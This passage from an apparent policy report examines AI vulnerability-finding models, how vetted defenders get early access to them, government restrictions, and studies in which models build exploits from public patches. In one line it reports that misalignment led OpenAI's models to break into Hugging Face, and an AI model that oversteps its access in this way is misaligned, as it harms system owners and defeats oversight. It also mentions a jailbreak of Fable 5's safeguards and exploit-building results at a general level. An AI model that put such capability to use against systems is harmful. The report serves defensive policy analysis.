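Developers can lengthen the lag by delaying the release of weights. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's 11-day delay for Kimi K3.1 Pro added little to lags of nearly five months. Maier reports that Moonshot also measured its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before release. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's network attack tests, perhaps because breaking into a company often depends more on stolen passwords and badly configured machines than on new exploits.

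A developer that permanently withholds its weights delays attackers only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3's weights, defenders would have gained 68 days against network attacks, until Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gain might have been larger for exploit building, because Moonshot had reduced that skill in its model.

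## How early access for vetted defenders works

A capability lag of four or five months gives defenders a head start only if some of them can use the stronger model during that time. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Z.ai all ran programmes that gave approved defenders a capable model, or a version with fewer restrictions, before others got it.

### From single flaws to whole models

Security researchers have long given defenders a head start on one flaw at a time. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maker and keeps the details secret until a patch is ready or a deadline passes, often after 90 days. Early access to a model gives defenders a similar head start with a tool that finds flaws. A single patch can fix a disclosed flaw but cannot protect the world's software from a new model, so defenders can only use the time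 to remove as many flaws as possible.

OpenAI initially held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The company feared widespread fake news, spam and impersonation scams, according to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks*. In what it called a staged release, OpenAI published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months and the complete model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with a few research partners, who studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

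In 2025, policy researchers proposed "differential access", or deciding who gets a model's cyber abilities in a way that favours defenders over attackers. They described three options. A developer can promote access by spreading a low-risk capability as widely as possible, even by publishing the model's weights. It can manage access by admitting many users after identity checks and then monitoring them. Or it can deny access by default and admit only a few users. The researchers recommended stricter options for more dangerous capabilities, but wanted some defenders to have access even under the strictest. They advised choosing defenders by how competently and safely they could use the model, and by how many other people depended on them.

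### Who gets in, and what they receive

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with a policy close to denying access by default. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected them to use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, examine compiled programs and try to break into their own systems. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

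On 2 June, Anthropic opened the programme to 150 more organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that they had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Demand had exceeded supply from the start. Organisations spent two months lobbying behind the scenes for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

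In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access in its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing's members moved into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
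| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individual applicants show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must confirm that they use multi-factor login and replace their API keys at least every seven days. For the two higher tiers, they also need background checks on staff and control over the devices their testers use. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has been in business for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the highest tier. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to check for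 misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

OpenAI put more weight on users' identities from the beginning. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity automatically and then get fewer refusals. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI said it expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its best models first. In April it announced places for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs.

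OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria for access, and wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it still released GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In practice, both companies made a lower tier easy to enter and decided access to the higher tiers case by case.

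By August, OpenAI's scheme, now called Daybreak, had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to refuse less and do some specialised work better. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that ordinary Sol completed 1.5 per cent of requests for advanced offensive work, such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins, compared with 2.0 per cent for Sol through Blue and 95.0 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

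Removing the filters made little difference to those requests because Sol's training still led it to refuse them. The test didn't cover log analysis or code review, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps an ordinary security team. Red customers don't get a better model for every purpose. On ExploitBench, with the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol through Blue scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI did not treat vetting as sufficient for every level of risk. Three days before it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, it delayed another model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. GPT-5.6-Cyber was one level below Critical.

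Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cybersecurity model of the year, on 5 November. OpenAI gave it first to a small group of Red customers and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. Shao adds that Google had begun using its Fairwind Program to give vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

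Z.ai gave defenders the shortest head start, the two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights. It planned to begin with selected launch partners and widen access gradually. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* reproduces an application form open to organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology. Z.ai had a new reason for caution because, according to its model card, the model's cyber abilities had grown faster than the company expected.

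The partners may have had less than two weeks' lead over Z.ai's other customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article published before the weights came out, lists the model as already available to subscribers and through Z.ai's API. Z.ai's filters still applied to those customers. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, a rule it could enforce only on its own service.

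### Who decides when the head start ends

Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that Z.ai's plan was a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics". The comparison fits how both companies chose partners, but their partners' advantage ended for different reasons.

Z.ai itself set the date when early access would end. Its partners knew roughly when everyone else could download the model, and they could test their systems with the model attackers would later have. If a partner had needed another week to fix something critical, Z.ai could have waited. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same design.

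Anthropic never planned to put Mythos Preview on general sale, let alone publish its weights. Its partners' head start in exploit building ended when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, on a date Anthropic couldn't control. In April, nobody could have told the partners whether it would last three months or twelve. An organisation that got Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement had 143 days, while one that joined on 2 June had 87. A security team that Anthropic first approved in October had no head start over GLM-5.3, though Mythos 5.1 may still have given it an advantage over attackers using open-weight models.

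GPT-6 Cyber is a similar case to Mythos Preview. OpenAI planned to admit more customers, but only ones it had approved, and to keep the model on its own servers.

Advice about delay should also differ between the two designs. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.3's weights for 90 days, the usual period before disclosing a software flaw, its partners could have gained another 76 days, unless another developer published an equally capable model first. Anthropic could not have gained such time by keeping Mythos Preview restricted after 28 August, because from then on anyone able to run GLM-5.3 could build exploits about as well. The restriction then mainly affected attackers who could not run GLM-5.3 and defenders whom Anthropic had not admitted.

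### The June 2026 order

A government can also end defenders' access to a hosted model. The US order of 12 June barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It took effect immediately and led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), the government did not publish the order, so Anthropic's account is the main description of it.

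In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix any flaws, and it had revealed only minor, already known ones. This first account did not mention that Fable 5 had written exploit code in one case. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

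Defenders whom Anthropic had vetted for Mythos 5 also lost access to it, even though the reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's other models were unaffected, so Glasswing partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

Two days later, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, and other security leaders published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and SC Media later counted more than 100. The signatories wrote that a model has to recognise insecure code to write secure code, so this ability shouldn't count as offensive. They also said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could reproduce the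 findings. They considered it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without good reason, because Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

The signatories argued that losing Mythos-class models was dangerous, but also wrote that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. These arguments are in tension, because defenders could have used other models for a few weeks with little difficulty if Mythos-class models were not uniquely good. If losing them was dangerous, they must have offered something the others lacked, and attackers would have wanted it too. The signatories had a stronger argument about the evidence for the order, because a technique that produces the same result on models already on sale is a poor reason to withdraw one of them.

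Vetted defenders were the first to regain access. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). According to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), there were more than 100 of these partners, which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the letter didn't mention Fable 5. The government had therefore allowed Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards, back into use before Fable 5, which had them, because it trusted the Mythos 5 users. Foreign defenders, including those in allied countries, still had to wait.

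The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Under a separate executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it.

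OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. It limited GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration, and The Next Web reports that Sol went at first to 20 government-approved partners. On 3 August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) criticised the handling of both cases as opaque and unpredictable. They warned that customers who couldn't count on American models would adopt Chinese ones, and pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June order. The rise reflects investors' expectations and isn't evidence that any security team had switched, although no government could disable copies of GLM-5.2 that users had already downloaded.

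### Whom the programmes leave out

The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, objects that tiered access favours large, well-known companies over smaller ones. Big firms can also better afford the lawyers and lobbyists who help them get access. The first list of Glasswing partners supports the complaint.

Anthropic's defence is that these companies' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target. If Google fixes Chrome or the Linux maintainers fix the kernel, a hospital benefits without applying for access. This is a good reason to admit the major suppliers first, but a weaker one for keeping the hospital waiting, because Google will not find the mistakes in the hospital's own software or server setup.

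R Street also argues that restricting access doesn't keep such tools from attackers. It cites a test by the security company Aisle in which all eight open-weight models detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so they didn't have to find it in a whole operating system. The test also covered only detection, and on ExploitBench even the later GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. So in the spring, restricting access probably withheld more from attackers who wanted working exploits than from those looking for flaws.

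A small team maintaining open-source software may get a powerful model but have nobody free to deal with its reports. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94 per cent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year. To help such teams, OpenAI pays outside experts to check findings and prepare fixes through a scheme called Patch the Planet, which by autumn covered 65 projects. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and later created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits pay for scans, but only the experts and the donations can relieve overworked maintainers.

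Organisations without direct access can also benefit. OpenAI lets security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into their products, and Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for customers who never prompt the model themselves. A hospital that would fail the vetting, or has nobody to use the model, can buy the finished work. OpenAI is also offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others, according to its *Daybreak* page. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) had urged Cairncross as early as 13 May to expand controlled use by trusted defenders.

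Admitting more people makes leaks more likely. If 200 organisations each filled 75 places, attackers would have 15,000 people to deceive, bribe or steal login details from. Short-lived keys make stolen access less useful, and since September OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, physical devices that a thief can't copy remotely. A developer can also close a compromised account, which makes this kind of leak far less serious than the theft of a model's weights, but the thief keeps any exploit the model has already built. Identity checks offer little protection against an approved user who decides to misuse the model, and none against the model itself. OpenAI warns that reduced safeguards also raise the risk from misaligned models. Misalignment led its own models to break into Hugging Face.

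Stricter vetting would reduce some of these risks, but it takes time. Even the two days Anthropic aims for in its lowest tier could be too long during an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Defenders can apply in advance, and Anthropic lets applicants for a higher tier use a lower one while they wait. OpenAI wants to automate more of the checks. Automatic checks work well for facts such as a person's name or a company's registration, but they can't verify that a tester has permission to attack a particular system, so Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance.

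Z.ai's answer to these problems is to publish the model. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control those tools. Axios quotes the company as writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". Publishing the weights does remove the queue, the nationality check and the risk of losing access overnight. The defenders who gain most are skilled people whom the programmes turn away or can't reach, such as an independent researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't operate.

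But attackers get the model on the same day, and Z.ai had ways to help many of the excluded defenders without giving it to attackers. Under its Open Source Shield initiative, it planned to audit selected projects and provide model access for defensive work. It also offered to scan maintainers' public code with a GLM model. Scanning could give maintainers who mainly need a list of flaws what they need while the weights stayed on Z.ai's servers, but it wouldn't help a team that has to analyse stolen credentials on its own machines.

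## From a vulnerability found to a user protected

Before the discovery of a flaw can protect users, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it to the program's maintainers and write a fix. The maintainers then have to release the fix in a new version, and users have to install it. Claude Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but most of the flaws it found in open-source software had not yet been through all of these steps when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026.

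### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about six weeks after the programme's launch, it and roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 its partners had fixed. Companies often repair their own products without announcing each flaw, so outsiders can't count the repairs.

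Indirect evidence suggests that many fixes reached customers. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Software makers usually disclose a flaw in their own product once they have a fix. But the rise doesn't show how many of these flaws were found by Mythos Preview.

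The record for open-source software is more detailed. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and publishes running totals on a dashboard. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026), and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026).

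| Stage | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The May figures for checked and confirmed flaws cover only flaws Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Some maintainers ask Anthropic to send findings without checking them first, so the number reported can exceed the number confirmed.

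When GLM-5.3 became available to download, maintainers had therefore fixed about 420 of the flaws found in Anthropic's scans. By 2 November they had fixed 629, or 12 per cent of those reported. That share will probably rise, because Anthropic had sent about half of the reports in the previous ten weeks and its policy gave maintainers 90 days.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. His later VulnCheck article, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, while 629 includes every finding for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Garrity's own research also suggests that 217 is too low, since he has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue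 of vulnerabilities to Anthropic. But his broader complaint holds with either number. Between late August and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws while maintainers fixed 208.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the May figures because almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also objected, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic says that publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users. That is a good reason to keep the flaws secret, but it doesn't explain why there is no total for the partners' fixes.

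### How serious the findings were

By November, reviewers had checked only 17 per cent of the flaws. They confirmed 94.2 per cent of those as valid, but Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if it duplicates another or the maintainers decline to fix it.

The severity ratings were less reliable. In May, reviewers agreed that 62.4 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had rated high or critical belonged in that range. Garrity later compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, so a maintainer who trusted its ratings would have treated nearly all of them as urgent. The maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent high or critical.

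Mythos Preview produced five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. After hours of checking, the curl team, led by Daniel Stenberg, accepted only one, of low severity. Garrity reports that the team later rejected 19 of 34 findings from Anthropic, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had nine left to assess. The later figures rest on a LinkedIn post by Stenberg that Cornelißen could not view. One project can't represent the hundreds that Anthropic scanned, but curl's experience shows how much work a wrong report can create.

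Since 26 October, curl has required low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities to be reported as public issues, because it was receiving so many reports from all sources. This saves the maintainers some work, but it also lets attackers read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

### Why volunteers fall behind

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" in its reporting. Its reviewers checked 1,368 findings between 26 August and 2 November, about 20 a day. At that pace, they would need more than four years to check the 31,590 still waiting, even if Claude found nothing new.

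Anthropic has tried to get around this queue with a scanning service that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). According to Cornelißen, nearly 5,000 reports were sent unchecked. Maintainers get the information sooner but have to check it themselves. Some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

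Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched flaws, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the typical wait must be longer. Another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity had not reached the maintainers.

AI can both find flaws and write patches, but experienced maintainers are still needed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the exploits, or wrote code that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying mistake. The models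 may do better on simpler vulnerabilities, but a maintainer can't know in advance whether a particular patch is sound.

Checking flaws carefully before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. KIberblick, which published Cornelißen's article, uses AI to search for flaws in open-source software. It verifies every finding and includes a reproducible demonstration. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. These are KIberblick's own figures. A small programme can also choose projects with responsive maintainers, so Anthropic might not get the same result by copying the method.

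### Owners who search their own code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, moved much faster. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that the model found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April it shipped 423 security fixes in total, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

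Before Mozilla got Mythos Preview, its engineers had built a system around earlier models. The system wrote and ran a test for each suspected flaw, dismissed those it couldn't reproduce, removed duplicates, and fed the rest into Mozilla's normal process for tracking and fixing bugs. When Mythos Preview arrived, the engineers only had to swap in the new model. Even so, more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes long days of work. Few open-source projects could assemble a team of that size.

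The 271 fixes can't be counted as 271 prevented attacks, because an attacker normally needs to combine several high-severity bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Mozilla also rates a bug as high severity when it shows signs of being exploitable, such as certain memory errors, and doesn't usually build an exploit to check. Early access doesn't explain all of the improvement either. Mozilla found less than a tenth as many flaws in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, but it credits its later success to better techniques as well as better models.

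Other owners have also fixed their own code quickly. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be less serious than a vulnerability, so that number isn't directly comparable with the 629 open-source fixes. But companies that scan their own code can assign paid staff to fix what they find and don't have to persuade anyone outside the company to act.

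For open-source software, the slowest step is therefore the human work between finding a flaw and finishing its fix. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) cites experts who reached the same conclusion. When a software maker has enough staff to write fixes quickly, more of the delay comes from shipping and installing them.

### Why a fix can help attackers

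A fix often becomes public before it protects anyone. Developers of open-source software add it to the public code first and ship it to users in a later release. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out which flaw the change removes, and attack people who still have the old version. The patch gap is the time between when a fix becomes visible and when it reaches users' machines.

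*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study at Anthropic by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), has some of the best figures on how long fixes take to reach users. The Firefox fixes in the study had been public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released them. Firefox then downloads updates automatically, but the user has to restart it to apply them. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of machines and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider both relatively fast, since companies often take many weeks or months to patch their software.

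These delays used to be less dangerous because turning a fix into an exploit required rare skills and a lot of time. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws.

Xiao and colleagues tested how much AI shortens this work. They gave several Claude models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, its counterpart to Chrome's V8. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the patched flaws, finishing the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 exploited two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each.

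The researchers also tested 21 patches for the Windows kernel. This was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to compare the compiled programs. Mythos Preview was the only model to build full exploit chains, which take an attacker from an ordinary account to complete control of the machine. It built eight, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14, and it built a full exploit chain for one of the flaws rated "unlikely". Administrators who use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be delaying the wrong ones.

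The tests leave out some of the difficulty of a real attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's protections. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run code on the machine. Attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Mythos Preview was available only to vetted defenders when the study came out in June.

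### GLM-5.3 against Firefox and Chrome

In October, Epoch AI ran a similar experiment with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, Epoch gave the model the information that was public when that version came out. The model had to find security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and use them to attack the version people were running. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt.

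GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions, for about $1,000 each. An attempt succeeded if the model could read a file on the computer of someone who had only opened a web page. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours. Unlike Xiao and colleagues, the team tested the complete browser, so the model also had to get past the protections outside the JavaScript engine.

The $1,000 figure doesn't include the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal could skip some of that. The team needed the offline environment to keep later information from the model, which isn't a concern for someone attacking the current version. But an unskilled person with $1,000 would probably not get the same result on a first attempt.

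The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, so the public fixes were not enough by themselves. The model found this flaw without help. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Later versions should therefore be harder to attack in this way, although they did not measure how much harder.

Attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days later, as a candidate for such a model. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

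No provider, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise but considered their actions otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. GLM-5.2 had also refused none of CAISI's ExploitBench tasks.

The experiment shows why the date of a fix matters. If Mozilla shipped a fix in April and a user installed it in May, GLM-5.3 came too late to help anyone exploit that flaw on the user's machine. If the fix appears in public code in October, anyone able to run GLM-5.3 can start using it to develop an exploit the same day. A late fix is still better than leaving the flaw for attackers to discover, but it puts users who haven't yet installed it in danger that an early fix would largely have avoided.

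### Ways to shorten the gap

Faster releases directly reduce the time users are exposed, and Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, shortening the wait for a release from 19 days to seven would cut users' exposure from 17 days to five, or by about 70 per cent. Five days is still enough time for a prepared attacker. The calculation assumes that the weekly release includes every new fix, but some fixes spend longer in testing.

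Developers can also keep a fix private until they are ready to ship it. Ament and colleagues recommend this, and also advise against patching several flaws together if an attacker could combine them. Private fixes are awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers normally review each other's changes in public. But publishing early has become riskier. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions a maintainer of the programming language OCaml whose proposed security fix drew a scan within ten minutes. Secrecy ends when the update ships, because attackers can then compare the old and new versions of the finished program, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

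Once an update is released, protection depends on how quickly people install it. Automatic updates save time, especially if they don't need a restart, but they also spread mistakes faster. Companies stagger updates partly so that a faulty one doesn't disable every machine at once. A company might reasonably accept that risk for web browsers, which open untrusted pages all day, but be more cautious with a hospital's medical records system.

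Anthropic is also shortening the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw. For reports made from January 2027, the limit drops from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before releasing full technical details, and will negotiate longer schedules for some critical infrastructure, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news article.

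Anthropic shortened its deadline because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Garrity found that maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. If defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers presumably can too, so 90 days of secrecy protects users less than it used to. But a shorter deadline also gives overworked volunteer maintainers less time to write a fix, and if they miss it, publication gives attackers the details of an unpatched flaw.

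In 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects vulnerability reports from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury Department runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Open-source software providers also take part. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that one of its aims is to reduce duplicate scanning, and that it had begun taking in reports by the time it was announced.

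A shared list could spare maintainers from checking the same flaw several times, and a good ranking would counter the inflated severity ratings. But The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* criticised the launch for explaining little about how the system works. The system's effect on open-source software will depend largely on whether it also provides people to write and test fixes. It will also need strong security, because a central list of serious unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a thief.

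Developers can reduce the need for patches by rewriting critical parts of a program in languages such as Rust that prevent many memory errors, or by redesigning a component so that a whole type of attack stops working. Mozilla had blocked a common route out of Firefox's protected area with such a redesign, and its engineers later saw in the logs from their AI searches that the models repeatedly tried that route and failed. This kind of protection doesn't depend on finding each flaw before an attacker does, but rewriting old software can take years.

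### Devices that rarely update

A head start of a few months can do little for equipment whose owners install updates once a year or never. Xiao and colleagues give industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household devices as examples. Some can stop for maintenance only at fixed times, and others run software that only the manufacturer can change. Cornelißen reports that Epoch AI's researchers were especially worried about home routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months. If the manufacturer has closed or ended support for a device, there may be no update at all.

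Early access can even make such a device slightly less safe. Suppose a defender uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a hospital's drug pumps in May. The manufacturer publishes a fix in July, but the hospital can't take the pumps out of service until January. From the end of August, an attacker can use GLM-5.3 to study the fix and attack pumps that don't have it. If the defender hadn't found the flaw, the attacker would have had to find it without the fix as a clue.

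The hospital can still use the time before January to make the pumps harder to reach. It can put them on a separate network, restrict who can log in to the computers that control them, and watch for unusual traffic. Anthropic recommends similar measures, such as multi-factor login and detailed logging, because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time. Kovacs reports that Anthropic has also started a programme with 11 security firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial systems. For equipment like the pumps, early access may be most useful as a warning about which machines to isolate.

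## Calculating what a head start is worth

A head start protects people only if defenders patch their systems or put other protections in place before attackers get an equally capable tool, whether that is the withheld AI model or a substitute. Commey published a mathematical model of this race in July 2026 and revised it in October. Most of its inputs are assumptions, so developers can't use it to decide how long to hold back a particular AI model. It is more useful for working out which quantities matter most and how far one can make up for another.

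### Four policies and three groups

Commey starts with a developer that has finished training a useful but dangerous model. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers permanently. Under a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders the model and later publishes the weights with safeguards. It can also publish the weights immediately, with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. The defender-first policy resembles Z.ai's plan for GLM-5.3. Project Glasswing is closer to controlled access, because Anthropic never planned to publish Mythos Preview's weights.

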